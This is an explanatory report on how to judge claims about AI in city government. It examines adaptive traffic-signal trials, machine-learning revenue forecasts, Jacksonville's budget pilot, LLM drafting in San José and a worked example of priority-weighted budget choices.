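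The team used video of the morning, midday and afternoon peaks to count vehicles and measure delay and queues on 57 lane groups, including those on the cross streets. A lane group is the set of lanes that serves one movement from one direction. On the study's overall index, 35 of the 56 lane groups with enough traffic to analyse got worse when the adaptive system was on, and only about 5 percent improved.

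The index combines traffic volume, delay and queue length. It allows for changes in traffic, so a lane group can count against the system if its traffic fell and its delay did not. The result is milder for delay alone, which increased significantly in 23 of the 57 lane groups, did not change significantly in 32 and decreased in two. The study's results chapter is the better source for these numbers, because the abstract swaps two of the percentages and gives the share with longer delays as 56 percent instead of 40.

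Both significant decreases were for northbound traffic on Neil Street where it crosses Kirby Avenue. At midday, the four through movements at that junction changed as follows:

| Average time stopped per vehicle | Coordinated timings | Adaptive control |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Street, northbound | 19.6 s | 13.7 s |
| Neil Street, southbound | 17.1 s | 22.6 s |
| Kirby Avenue, eastbound | 24.5 s | 61.8 s |
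| Kirby Avenue, westbound | 14.9 s | 32.1 s |

The average time across all four movements at this junction, weighted by traffic, rose from about 19 seconds to 30. An evaluator who only drove north along Neil Street would have reported a 30 percent improvement.

One weakness of the study is that nearly all of its figures compare one hour on one day with one hour on another. Its statistical tests treat the 30 or so signal cycles within each hour as the sample, so they cannot show whether a whole day was unusual. The researchers could partly explain 20 of the 35 deteriorations by factors such as more cars arriving on red or the system miscounting traffic. They found no reasonable explanation for the other 15. The study is good evidence that the installation on Neil Street performed poorly in 2017, but weak evidence about adaptive control elsewhere.

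### How bad the old timings were

A system improves traffic more when the signal timings it replaces were bad. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer who developed a retiming method similar to Google's, told Scientific American that the results, including his own, all depend on the baseline.

His team tested the method in Birmingham, Michigan, a city with 34 signals, most of which have no vehicle detectors. More than three-quarters of the signals had not been retimed in over two years. Using location data from General Motors cars, the team found that better offsets would help on two of the city's three main corridors, and changed them in March 2022. In *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data*, Wang, Jerome and colleagues (2024) compared the three weeks before the change with the three weeks after. On Adams Road, average delay per junction fell by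 12.2 percent, from 13.9 seconds to 12.2. On Old Woodward Avenue it fell by 3.8 percent, from 18.3 seconds to 17.6, though it rose slightly at midday.

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in delay of "up to 20%", a figure that matches only the morning peak on Adams Road. The University of Michigan's press version, *Optimized traffic signal timing approach cuts delays 20%, real-world test shows* (2024), leaves "up to" out of its headline. A mayor who read only that headline would expect about 1.6 times the average gain on the street that improved more and about five times the gain on the other.

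Wang and colleagues did not measure side streets, arguing that changing the offsets could not affect them if each road kept its share of green time. This is reasonable for most side-street traffic, but drivers who turn onto the main road may reach the next signal at a worse moment. The researchers also compared each corridor only with its own past, though the third main corridor could have shown how traffic changed in the same weeks.

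Toronto set a harder test when it looked for a replacement for SCOOT. The city received seven proposals and installed two of the systems at a total of 22 junctions, InSync on part of Yonge Street and SCATS on part of Sheppard Avenue. It kept its safety rules in force during the trial, including longer crossing times for older people and small children. An outside engineering consultant analysed performance, and a second consultant monitored the scoring for fairness. Only SCATS passed, so the city had just one supplier to negotiate with. In peak hours, SCATS cut travel time by 2.6 percent beyond what coordinated signals had already achieved.

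That number is much smaller than Birmingham's, but the two measure different things. Travel time includes the minutes spent driving between junctions. If a ten-minute trip includes three minutes of delay at signals, cutting the delay by 12 percent shortens the trip by less than 4 percent. The Toronto result is also an improvement over coordinated signals, while Birmingham started from timings that nobody had looked at for years. The trial also did not compare the two products directly, since each ran on a different street.

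The Surtrac pilot in Pittsburgh remains the best-known early result. Its developers reported travel times about 25 percent shorter at nine junctions in 2012. A city shouldn't plan its budget around a result that old from so few junctions, particularly when the system's own developers measured it.

### Recent claims without a published design

The newest field results are the least well documented. In August 2025, San Anselmo, California, put an AI controller in charge of its busiest junction. It tracks cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians and simulates the traffic up to ten times a second before choosing among permitted timings. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that it cut time in traffic by about 30 percent and saved drivers a combined 91 hours. The summary omits the dates compared and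 the period over which drivers saved the 91 hours, which could be a day or a month. At a single junction, a change in the season or nearby roadworks could account for part of the 30 percent.

Shanghai's traffic police announced in January 2026 that an AI model in use at 360 junctions had raised average vehicle speed by 12.9 percent, which would cut travel time by about 11 percent over the same distance. *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) gives the example of a junction near a hospital where speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 kilometres an hour. The AI had traced the jam to the hospital's full car park, and the city added a tidal lane, which changes direction with the main flow of traffic. The citywide figure may therefore combine the effects of signal timing and changes to the road layout. Either can be good advice, but another city can't expect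 the same gain from buying signal software alone. The authorities published no comparison with other junctions and planned to extend the system to 1,800 junctions by the end of October.

Bangkok reports travel times 10 to 41 percent shorter at 74 junctions with adaptive control but gives no average, according to Kurrant's *Bangkok Scales AI-Powered Traffic Signals After Cutting Travel Times Up to 41%* (2026). At one pair of junctions, the signal cycle fell from about 12 minutes to six. Because the original cycle was so long, an engineer retiming the signals by hand might have achieved much of the gain. Kurrant also presents 30 percent fewer stops and 10 percent lower emissions as early results of Google's separate project in Bangkok. These figures match the general potential that Google Research advertises based on its first partner cities, so Bangkok should not present them as its own results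 without local measurements.

### Simulated gains

Gains in simulators are often much larger than gains in the field, and in a sales presentation they are easily mistaken for field results. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut delay by 46.3 percent compared with fixed timing and by 34.4 percent compared with signals that respond to detectors. Both figures are averages over five simulation runs with medium traffic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* used a stronger baseline, detector-based control that the researchers had optimised, and found 11 to 32 percent less delay at one simulated junction, depending on the traffic movement. According to its introduction, several problems remain before such controllers are ready for the street.

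Sheppard Avenue in Toronto is one of the few places with both simulated and field results. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarises a study of a learned controller on 12 simulated junctions along the avenue. The controller cut vehicles' total time from 2,303 hours under the city's signal plan to 1,878, or by about 18 percent. The field trial of SCATS there produced a gain of 2.6 percent. The controllers and baselines differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much simulation overstates gains. But a council offered the 18 percent figure should ask why it is about seven times the field result.

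Even in a leading journal, the wording can make a simulated result look like a measured one. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission*, state in their abstract that adaptive signals in China's 100 most congested cities "reduced peak-hour trip times by 11%" and off-peak times by 8%. These figures come from simulations of the downtown road networks. The researchers used artificial trips, adjusted until average speeds matched real ones, and compared adaptive signals with fixed timings that they had also computed. The study is useful for judging where adaptive control might help, since simulated speeds hardly changed in some of the less congested cities, but its figures are not measured results for any city.

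### New traffic and displaced traffic

When a road gets faster, more people may drive on it. Some make trips they would otherwise have skipped or made by bus, which transport researchers call induced traffic. Others have moved from a parallel street or a quieter hour. In both cases the retimed road fills up again, but in the second case traffic falls somewhat on the street or at the hour the drivers left.

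Near capacity, a small increase in traffic can undo an improvement. Suppose 680 cars an hour use an approach with 40 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle and a saturation flow of 1,800 cars an hour, which puts demand at 85 percent of capacity. Webster's full formula from the previous section gives an average delay of about 35 seconds. Three more seconds of green cut it to 28 seconds, a fall of about a fifth. If traffic then grows by 5 percent, delay rises to 31 seconds and the gain shrinks to 13 percent. If traffic grows by 10 percent, the gain disappears. The additional drivers still benefit from their trips, so the green time isn't wasted, but the city no longer has the shorter waits it may have promised.

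How often this happens after a retiming is uncertain, because the published trials were not designed to detect it. Birmingham measured for three weeks after the change, and people may take months to change how they commute. In Champaign, traffic rose significantly on only four lane groups and fell on twelve, but drivers had only weeks to respond and most saw no drop in delay that might attract them. The simulation of Chinese cities could not estimate new trips. A city could learn more by counting traffic again after a year, on parallel streets as well as the retimed one.

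A signal change can shift queues to another junction well before commuters change how they travel. Franklin-Hodge points out that Green Light coordinates neighbouring signals but does not analyse whole corridors or networks. A change that looks good at one junction can send cars more quickly to another with less room for them to wait, where they may block the crossing. Engineers should therefore measure the next junctions downstream before they call the change a success.

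Induced traffic matters most for claims about the climate. Scientific American cites a 2022 Congressional Budget Office estimate that congestion causes about 2 percent of U.S. transportation emissions. Even a large, lasting cut in waiting could lower the total only slightly, and a small increase in driving could cancel that reduction.

### What a mayor can fairly announce

The average result across all the junctions a city changed is a fairer figure than the result at the best junction, and the mayor should give it together with the number of changes that engineers reversed. Based on what Boston has published, its mayor could say: "We changed the timing of more than 200 signals with Google's help. Drivers' delay at those signals fell by about 13 percent on average, and we undid the changes at about a third of the locations because they didn't help." Staff would first have to check whether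 the average includes the reversed changes. They should also add that the published figures don't cover pedestrians' waiting time.

She could not fairly say that congestion in Boston had fallen by 13 percent. The programme had reached little more than a quarter of the city's signals, so if delay were the same at every signal, the reduction across all of them would be between 3 and 4 percent. Boston's figure of nearly 4,000 gallons of fuel saved a year for each recommendation is an estimate, and she should call it one in a speech.

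A mayor's claims should also match how the test was designed. After a trial like Toronto's, with an outside analyst and a demanding baseline, she can say that the system shortened peak-hour trips by 2.6 percent on the street where the city tested it. If staff retimed the ten worst junctions and then measured only those junctions again, she can say that delay there has fallen since the change. To say that the new timings caused the fall, she would need figures from similar junctions that the city left alone.

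## Preparing budget advice: forecasts, spending searches and drafts

Engineers can measure delay within weeks of retiming a signal, but budget advice takes much longer to check. A city learns how accurate a revenue forecast was only when the fiscal year ends, and it may never learn whether a programme it cut was worth keeping. Anyone who receives budget advice therefore needs to know how it was made and where that method tends to fail.

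AI does four quite different jobs in city budgets:

| Job | Inputs | Method | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting revenue | Past collections, sometimes with local economic data | Finds patterns in past years and extends them | A predicted total for each tax or fee | Misses a turn in the economy |
| Searching past spending | Invoices, contracts and payment records | Matches similar records and flags unusual ones | A list of payments for staff to check | Flags payments that had a good reason |
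| Scoring programmes | Programmes, their costs and the council's priorities | Scores each programme against each priority | A ranked list | Rewards a well-written description |
| Drafting and summarising | Budget documents and an employee's instructions | An LLM writes the text | A memo, summary or set of slides | States a wrong figure in convincing prose |

### How software forecasts revenue

The simplest forecast takes the latest figure and adds the usual growth. An autoregressive model predicts the next quarter's revenue from the previous few quarters. Machine learning methods can also take in dozens of other figures, such as house prices and unemployment, and learn from past data which of them improve the forecast. Some can pick up patterns that a straight-line formula misses, for example that falling house prices hardly affect revenue until the fall is steep.

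An analyst then adjusts the result for things the data can't show, such as a shopping centre that is about to close. Small places may forecast by judgement alone. *Local government revenue forecasting* (2007), a study of California counties, confirmed earlier findings that smaller localities rely mostly on judgement.

*Univariate Long-Term Municipal Water Demand Forecasting* (2021) describes how researchers compared several models of water use in London, Ontario, Canada, and chose Prophet, a free forecasting program, for the city's new long-term forecast. Prophet splits past consumption into a trend and repeating patterns, such as higher use in summer, then extends each part into the future. The city can multiply the predicted consumption by its water rates to project the utility's revenue. Finance staff can inspect the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, which makes the forecast easier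 to question. But a model that uses only past consumption can't anticipate a new factory or the effect of a price rise.

### Machine learning against simpler methods

Some of the clearest figures on forecast error come from the Australian state of Victoria. In *Applying machine learning in tax revenue forecasting*, Wong and La (2024) compared seven machine learning methods with two simple ones for the state's finance department, using each to forecast revenue from payroll tax and land transfer duty, a tax on property sales. They trained the models on 71 quarters of data and tested them on the 40 quarters up to the end of 2019.

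The table shows some of their forecast errors, each divided by the error of a benchmark that assumes growth will match its past average. A value of 0.75 means an error 25 percent smaller than the benchmark's. The researchers used root mean squared error, which counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones.

| Method | Payroll tax, one quarter ahead | Payroll tax, four quarters ahead | Land transfer duty, one quarter ahead | Land transfer duty, four quarters ahead |
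|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| LASSO (a formula that drops unhelpful predictors) | 0.89 | 1.34 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees, each correcting the last) | 1.28 | 2.50 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Neural network | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

The autoregressive model gave the best payroll tax forecasts, however far ahead it looked. Payroll tax grows steadily, so its past values hold most of the useful information. For land transfer duty, which swings with the housing market, the machine learning method LASSO cut the error by 12 to 24 percent. Machine learning lost its advantage when the researchers removed the property data.

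Even that gain is uncertain, because it was only marginally significant in statistical tests. According to the paper's introduction, a different method, ridge regression, had 25 percent lower errors on land transfer duty, but in the detailed results it did worse than the benchmark no matter how far ahead the forecast was made.

Increasing the number of predictors from 23 to 166 slightly raised the errors of most methods. During the pandemic, LASSO and similar methods became the worst performers and the neural network the best. A budget director doesn't know in advance whether the coming year will be ordinary, so it seems safer to run two different kinds of model and investigate when their forecasts differ.

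Research on local governments gives machine learning little more support. *For Better or Worse?* (Chung, Williams and Do, 2022) found that conventional statistical methods forecast local revenue better overall, although one machine learning method, which predicts from the most similar past cases, did better on property tax. *Local government revenue forecasting methods* (Williams and Kavanagh, 2016) tested forecasts of 55 revenue series from 18 local governments. Forecasting software and simple smoothing methods, which give recent figures more influence than old ones, did best on monthly and quarterly data.

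How staff prepare the data may matter more than which forecasting model they use. Larson and Overton's *The Crucial Role of Preprocessing in Revenue Forecasting* summarises their study of more than 16 years of sales tax data from Texas cities. Adjusting for trends and seasons improved the forecasts, as did rescaling the figures so that a few extreme months didn't dominate. After this preparation, simple methods often matched machine learning. A small finance office could try the same steps in a spreadsheet before paying for new software.

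Machine learning may be more useful where official figures arrive late. *Nowcasting Italian Municipal Income with Nightlights* (2026) estimated residents' income in Italian municipalities from satellite images of lights at night. A neural network had a median error of about 4 percent and could produce estimates a year before the official tax data, while linear models extracted nothing useful. But residents' income isn't the same as municipal revenue, and the researchers warn against using the estimates in place of the official figures.

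A vendor selling machine learning forecasts should therefore be able to show their errors for years not used to build the model, next to an autoregressive model's errors for the same years.

### Why a high forecast costs more than a low one

Dallas was already preparing its next budget in April 2026 when it learned that sales tax revenue was running $5 million below projection (KERA News, *Dallas sees $5 million shortfall in projected sales tax revenues*, 2026). In Fort Worth, sales tax collections by July 2024 were 4.5 percent below the adopted budget (City of Fort Worth, 2024). Sales tax supplies a quarter of that city's general fund, so a full-year shortfall of that size would put the fund's revenue about 1.1 percent below budget.

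Cities in this position have to cut spending or raise taxes and fees, as The Texas Tribune's *Texas cities, counties pinch pennies amid slowing economy* (2025) describes. By the time a shortfall is clear, the city has already hired people and signed contracts, so it has to make deeper cuts to what it hasn't yet spent. If a city discovers a shortfall of 1 percent of its annual budget with a quarter of the year left, it has to cut 4 percent from the remaining months.

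A revenue forecast that is too low leaves a surplus, which the city can save or spend next year, though residents may have lost library hours or paid more tax than necessary.

A city can calculate how cautious to be if it puts a number on this difference. Suppose it decides that a dollar of shortfall does three times as much harm as a dollar of unplanned surplus. The expected harm is lowest when the chance of revenue falling below the budgeted amount is

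harm of surplus / (harm of surplus + harm of shortfall) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25 percent

If the central forecast is $400 million and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $12 million, the 25 percent point is about $392 million. If a dollar of shortfall does ten times as much harm as a dollar of surplus, the city should budget only $384 million. The $8 million difference comes from a judgement about harm, which forecasting software can't make for the city, so the council should see the central forecast and the safety margin separately.

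Kara and Şengüler (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Budget Forecasting Methods*, reviewed 69 studies and found that they largely neglected whether forecasts were too high or too low. The usual measures count a $10 million overestimate and a $10 million underestimate as equally bad, so a model can score best in a comparison even if its errors fall in the more expensive direction.

Politics can also affect forecasts made by people. *The role of economic and political factors in budget forecasting errors*, a study of Turkish metropolitan municipalities from 2011 to 2022, found larger errors in spending forecasts during election periods. Keeping the software's original forecast on file would also let a council see how much officials changed it before an election.

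### Searching past spending

A spending search starts by cleaning the records, so that "Acme Paving Inc." and "ACME PAVING" count as one vendor. The software can then look for payments to the same vendor with similar amounts, dates or invoice numbers, which may be duplicates. To compare prices, it groups similar purchases and flags vendors that charged one department more than another. LLMs can help with the grouping because invoices describe the same work in different words. To find overspending, the software compares a department's spending so far this year with its spending by the same point in earlier years.

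Most flagged payments may turn out to be fine, even if the software is good. Suppose a city paid 100,000 invoices and 200 of them were duplicates. A search that finds 90 percent of the duplicates and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other invoices will list 180 duplicates and 998 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of the flagged invoices are duplicates. The search is still useful because checking 1,178 invoices is far easier than checking 100,000, but the mayor shouldn't announce the total value of the list as waste.

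Someone who knows the work also has to check price differences against the contracts. Resurfacing a busy street at night costs more than resurfacing a quiet one by day, and the payment records may not show which it was.

### Jacksonville's pilot

In January 2025, Mayor Deegan's administration in Jacksonville signed a three-month pilot contract with C3.ai, a Californian company that sells AI software to large organisations. Jacksonville Today reported in *Jacksonville tests artificial intelligence in city budget process* (2025) that the city gave the company three years of revenue and spending data from three departments: Public Works, Public Libraries, and Parks, Recreation and Community Services. The software would look for spending patterns, which officials in the mayor's office would use to prepare the 2025-26 budget. Under this plan, people still decided what to propose and wrote it up,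 although some descriptions say AI would help "draft" the budget.

Deegan wanted finance staff to analyse spending as it happened instead of waiting for quarterly reports. She also hoped to find duplicate vendor contracts, isolate overspending and predict costs better. The city's chief information officer, Wanyonyi Kendrick, gave two more specific targets: departments that had budgeted too much or spent heavily at the end of the year under earlier administrations, and large vendors that might be charging different prices for similar work. The search could find large year-end payments, but three years of data cover only three year-ends, so it would have been hard to tell a habit from a coincidence.

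The pilot left out the sheriff's office, the largest part of the city's budget at about $630 million. The three chosen departments had combined operating budgets of about $168 million. In Jacksonville Today's *Why doesn’t Jacksonville use AI on sheriff’s budget?* (2025), the city's chief communications officer, Phil Perry, explained that the sheriff's office is a separate constitutional office and manages its own budget. The city had chosen three of the largest departments that report to the mayor. This is a reasonable place for a mayor to start, but the search could only find savings in services such as roads, parks and libraries. If the council had treated the results as a list of the city's best savings, it would have overlooked any savings in the police budget.

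Jacksonville paid about $9,500 of the pilot's $500,000 price. Microsoft covered $450,000 with credits and C3.ai another $40,500. Microsoft already provided cloud services to the city, and C3.ai's software runs on them. The suppliers thus covered 98 percent of the price, which could give them some influence over the advice and a better chance of selling the city a longer contract. Kendrick told Jacksonville Today that such a contract would need the council's support.

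The $500,000 covered three pilots, on revenue, spending and resilience, not just the spending search. The contract included a plan for software to help the Duval County Property Appraiser's Office value homes, which officials hoped would also improve property tax forecasts. A city without credits would need to budget for the full price. The search could still have paid for itself fairly easily, since savings of 0.3 percent in the three departments would have covered the entire $500,000.

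It is unclear whether the pilot saved anything. The mayor's office had promised to share data with the public and the council, and Deegan said the city would soon launch a dashboard on its use of AI. News4JAX's *Mayor Deegan ‘disappointed’ by millage rate vote* (2025) reports that the council passed the $2 billion budget for 2025-26 on 24 September 2025, but there is no record of whether the pilot affected it. Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights Budgeting* later used Jacksonville as an example for other cities, but it describes what the system looks for and gives no results.

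By June 2026, the city was using AI for many other tasks. *City of Jacksonville incorporates AI into accounting, permitting and other services* (Lister, 2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot assistant for all departments, software that takes in vendor invoices, a trial of AI in permit review and an app that matches pets with adopters. The city had also completed a contract management pilot and set up a committee to write an AI policy. The list includes no tool for analysing the budget. The city may have dropped the idea, or staff may be using what they learned in their ordinary work.

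The city's message about jobs had also changed. In 2025, Deegan said she was not looking to reduce the workforce, though some vacancies might stay unfilled. Lister reports that Deegan's office and the department directors had since told employees to use AI to serve residents with potentially fewer staff. In July, the City of Jacksonville's *Mayor Deegan Presents Proposed 2026-2027 Budget to City Council* (2026) announced a general fund of $2.03 billion without mentioning the pilot. A council member could still ask how many items the software flagged, how many of them the staff confirmed and how much money the city recovered.

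Like Jacksonville, Los Angeles hopes for savings. In July 2025, after the 2025-26 fiscal year had begun, the city council told its technology agency to report on how AI could create savings in that year's budget, according to the City of Los Angeles' *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2025).

### Scoring programmes against priorities

A traditional budget lists spending by department and type, such as salaries or fuel. Priority-based budgeting reorganises it around programmes, for example swimming lessons or pothole repair, so that officials can compare what each one contributes. It usually works in four steps:

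1. Staff list the programmes and estimate the full cost of each, including a share of supervisors and buildings.
2. The council states its priorities, such as safety or affordable housing.
3. Staff or software score each programme on how much it contributes to each priority.
4. The software multiplies the scores by the weights of the priorities, adds them up and ranks the programmes.

Changing the weights can reorder the list even if every score stays the same. Errors can also enter before the weighting, because budgets rarely record costs by programme and somebody has to estimate how much of a park manager's salary belongs to swimming lessons. If the estimate is too high, the lessons look like poor value.

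The scores are also easy to get wrong. If an LLM scores programmes from written descriptions, a department that mentions "public safety" in every paragraph may score higher than one that describes its work plainly. Payroll and record-keeping can score badly because they serve no priority directly, although every other programme needs them. Two programmes may also both score highly while doing much the same thing.

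The Florida League of Cities reports that Collier County used an AI system from Tyler Technologies, which sells software to governments, to identify nearly 500 programmes and their costs. Scoring 500 programmes against five priorities would require 2,500 scores, and a committee that spent two minutes on each score would need more than 80 hours. Software can propose the scores much faster, but then few people will read them all. Staff should at least check the programmes near the bottom of the list, where a wrong score could lead to a cut.

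The League also credits Collier's system with "uncovering millions in savings". It doesn't say how much of this money the county stopped spending. A low-ranking programme is only a possible saving until elected officials vote to cut it, and they may have good reasons to keep it.

### Drafting and summarising

LLMs are the easiest of these tools to start using, since an employee only has to give one a document and ask for a summary. San Diego staff use Copilot and Google's Gemini to prepare slides for council presentations, according to Axios' *How San Diego is using AI* (2026). Boulder County's training slides for finance staff, *AI in Gov Finance* (2025), recommend precise instructions. They advise employees to name the department and quarter and ask about the budget variance, the difference between planned and actual spending, instead of asking for a summary of "this report".

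An LLM can misinterpret budget figures even when its instructions are precise. If a department with a $5 million budget has spent $4 million after nine months, an LLM might report that it is $1 million under budget. But the department has used 80 percent of its money in 75 percent of the year, and at this rate it will spend $5.33 million by the end of the year. Checking the $1 million figure against the source wouldn't reveal the problem, because the subtraction is correct. The reader has to know that three months remain. The $5.33 million projection could also be badly wrong if the department pays for most of its road repairs in summer.

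LLMs also make things up. In *Liberal mayor proudly outsources part of his job to ChatGPT*, O'Brien (2025) reports that a school official in Fresno, California, had to resign after she said she had trusted a chatbot too much and it had fabricated information in a document. Invented figures are easier to catch than missing ones, because a reader can look up only the numbers that appear in a summary.

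Software can also help check budget documents. *New AI tools to cut workload in city budgeting* (Andrews, 2025) describes a free tool that compares a city's budget document with the standards of the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA) and points out gaps. Meeting these standards makes a budget clearer and more complete, but doesn't show that its forecasts are right or its priorities sensible.

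Documents written by people need such checks too. In her 2026 budget speech, Deegan claimed that each tax dollar gave residents nearly $3 in value. The claim came from a report by the city's chief of analytics, which relied more on national research and economic models than on measurements in Jacksonville. Action News Jax's *Investment or Spin?* found that an earlier version of the report put the return on roads at $264 per person in one place and $235 in another, and that its total didn't match the supporting calculation. The broadcaster doesn't describe the report as produced by AI. Software could easily have caught the mismatched numbers, but whether public spending should be called an investment is for people to debate.

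### San José and the $5.6 billion budget

The best-known case of a chatbot in city budgeting is San José, where ChatGPT helped draft the $5.6 billion budget, the Associated Press reported in July 2025. The story, by O'Brien, focuses on Mayor Matt Mahan, who was encouraging the city's nearly 7,000 employees to use AI. It doesn't say which parts of the budget ChatGPT worked on, what staff asked it to do or how much of its text they kept.

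In San José, a council-manager city, the manager's staff prepare the proposed budget, while the mayor issues budget messages that set out priorities and recommend changes for the council to vote on. "Helped draft" could mean that ChatGPT helped write one of these messages, summarised requests from departments or edited the text around the tables. The report gives no evidence that ChatGPT forecast the revenue or decided how much each department should get, so it would be wrong to say that AI wrote the budget.

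The report is clearer about other uses. Mahan's aides ask ChatGPT to help draft talking points for his appearances at events, and he uses ChatGPT-written background memos when he makes speeches. The city had bought 89 ChatGPT licences for just over $35,000. Mahan estimated that AI would make some office staff 20 to 50 percent more productive.

The most detailed example is a grant application. Andrea Arjona Amador, who leads electric mobility programmes at the city's transportation department, set up a custom version of ChatGPT to organise letters about grants and track due dates. It then helped her draft a 20-page proposal, which won $12 million for electric vehicle chargers. The Trump administration later withdrew the money, and she pitched a similar proposal to a regional funder. The division of work is fairly clear, since she chose the project and the tool sorted information and helped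 with the writing.

Mahan says that people still have to verify what ChatGPT produces and ask questions about it. His office could make this possible for the budget by keeping the staff's prompts and ChatGPT's drafts. A council member could then compare them with the final text to see what ChatGPT contributed.

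## Checking a budget recommendation with a worked example

Once staff or an LLM has scored the programmes, the rest of a budget recommendation is arithmetic that anyone with a spreadsheet can repeat. The example below uses an invented city with $10 million to spend.

### Five bids for $10 million

Five departments send in bids. Each bid has a cost and two scores from 0 to 10, one for economic benefit and one for social need. The software combines the scores using a weight, w, on economic benefit:

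weighted score = w × economic benefit + (1 − w) × social need

For road resurfacing at a weight of 60 percent, this gives 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6.

| Bid | Cost | Economic benefit | Social need | Score at 60% | Score at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road resurfacing | $4m | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Youth centres | $3m | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Bus lanes | $3m | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Police overtime | $4m | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
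| Flood drains | $3m | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The software then looks for the affordable set with the highest total. Even the cheapest four bids cost $13 million, so the city can fund three at most. A set of three can't include both roads and police, because it would cost $11 million. That leaves seven sets:

| Set | Cost | Economic total | Social total | Score at 60% | Score at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
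| Roads, bus lanes, drains | $10m | 20 | 16 | **18.4** | 17.6 |
| Roads, youth centres, bus lanes | $10m | 17 | 18 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| Bus lanes, police, drains | $10m | 17 | 18 | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| Roads, youth centres, drains | $10m | 16 | 19 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| Youth centres, bus lanes, drains | $9m | 13 | 22 | 16.6 | **18.4** |
| Youth centres, bus lanes, police | $10m | 14 | 20 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Youth centres, police, drains | $10m | 13 | 21 | 16.2 | 17.8 |

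With 60 percent of the weight on economic benefit, the software recommends roads, bus lanes and drains. With 40 percent, it recommends youth centres, bus lanes and drains, and leaves $1 million unspent. The switch comes where the two totals are equal:

20w + 16(1 − w) = 13w + 22(1 − w)

This simplifies to 13w = 6, so w is about 46 percent. The set with roads wins if the weight is higher, and the set with youth centres wins if it is lower.

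Choosing the weight is the political decision, because it sets how much economic benefit the city would give up to meet more social need, and no data can show the right answer. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, makes a similar distinction, offering a framework for advice without setting objectives or making policy decisions. An analyst who leaves the weight at the software's default of 60 percent has chosen roads over youth centres before any councillor sees the list.

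The city also needs to decide what to do with the unspent $1 million. The calculation gives leftover money no value, although the city could add it to reserves or use it to repair the worst few streets.

### Changing the weights and the scores

The first check is to run the calculation with several weights. In this example, bus lanes and drains are selected at every weight, so the council could approve them quickly and spend its time on roads and youth centres. Police overtime is never selected, so a councillor who wants it would have to challenge the scores or the costs.

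A percentage weight is hard to judge without knowing how far apart the bids' scores are. If every bid scored 6 or 7 for economic benefit, even a large weight on it would hardly separate them. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, therefore recommends swing weighting, which accounts for the gap between the best and worst options on each criterion. Here, councillors would compare a rise in economic benefit from 2 to 9 with a rise in social need from 3 to 9, and say how much more they value one than the other. The 2020 Green Book, quoted in Designing Buildings' *Multi criteria decision analysis*, explicitly did not recognise simple weighting and scoring as a valid objective method. The example uses that simple method, so its totals are a starting point for discussion and can't prove that one set is best.

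The next check is to change the scores within their uncertainty. Suppose each could be one point too high or too low. At the 60 percent weight, the winning set leads by one point, and a one-point error in a single score changes a total by at most 0.6, so the recommendation stays the same. But two errors can change it. If economic benefit should be 8 for roads and 7 for police, the set with police wins by 18.0 to 17.8.

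If each of the ten scores can stay the same, rise by one or fall by one, there are 59,049 combinations, and a computer can try them all. The original set is the outright winner in 67 percent of them, and bus lanes are in the winning set in more than 90 percent. Staff could reasonably tell the mayor that bus lanes are a fairly safe choice and that the full list is less certain.

The switching point also falls to 42 percent if youth centres score 8 for social need instead of 9, and rises to 50 percent if they score 10. Councillors who disagree over whether the weight should be 45 or 48 percent are therefore arguing about a smaller difference than a likely error in one score would make to the switching point.

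### The runner-up and the bids nobody scored

The next step is to ask for the runner-up. At the 60 percent weight, two sets tie for second place, one point behind. One replaces roads with police. The other replaces drains with youth centres, so it funds both roads and youth centres. Those two bids look like alternatives in the winning sets, but a mayor who had promised both could fund them by giving up the drains. She would have to decide whether that is worth the risk of flooding, which she can't do if she sees only the top recommendation.

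The fourth check is to look for bids that someone removed before scoring. Suppose the library department asked for $3 million for repairs, which would have scored 6 for economic benefit and 7 for social need. The repairs would match or beat bus lanes and drains on both criteria, for the same cost. At the 60 percent weight, they would replace drains and raise the total to 19.0. At 40 percent, they would replace bus lanes. Changing the weights or the other five bids' scores would not reveal the missing bid. A checker has to compare the departments' original requests with the list the software received, then ask who removed each missing bid and why.

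### Tracing figures and repeating an LLM's answer

A small error in a cost can matter more than an error in a score, because the budget is a hard limit. Suppose the last resurfacing contract shows that the roads will cost $4.5 million, not $4 million. Every set of three that includes roads now exceeds the budget. At the 60 percent weight, the software recommends bus lanes, police and drains instead, which moves $4 million to the police.

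Staff should therefore trace each figure to an entry in the ledger, the city's record of its transactions. Future work has no entry yet, so staff can use the cost of the last similar job or a signed quotation. This is worth doing even when a bid seems to be written by a person, because a figure from a chatbot could easily end up in an ordinary spreadsheet. The City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026) found that 18 of 27 departments used AI tools or software with AI built in, for tasks that included preliminary research and data analysis.

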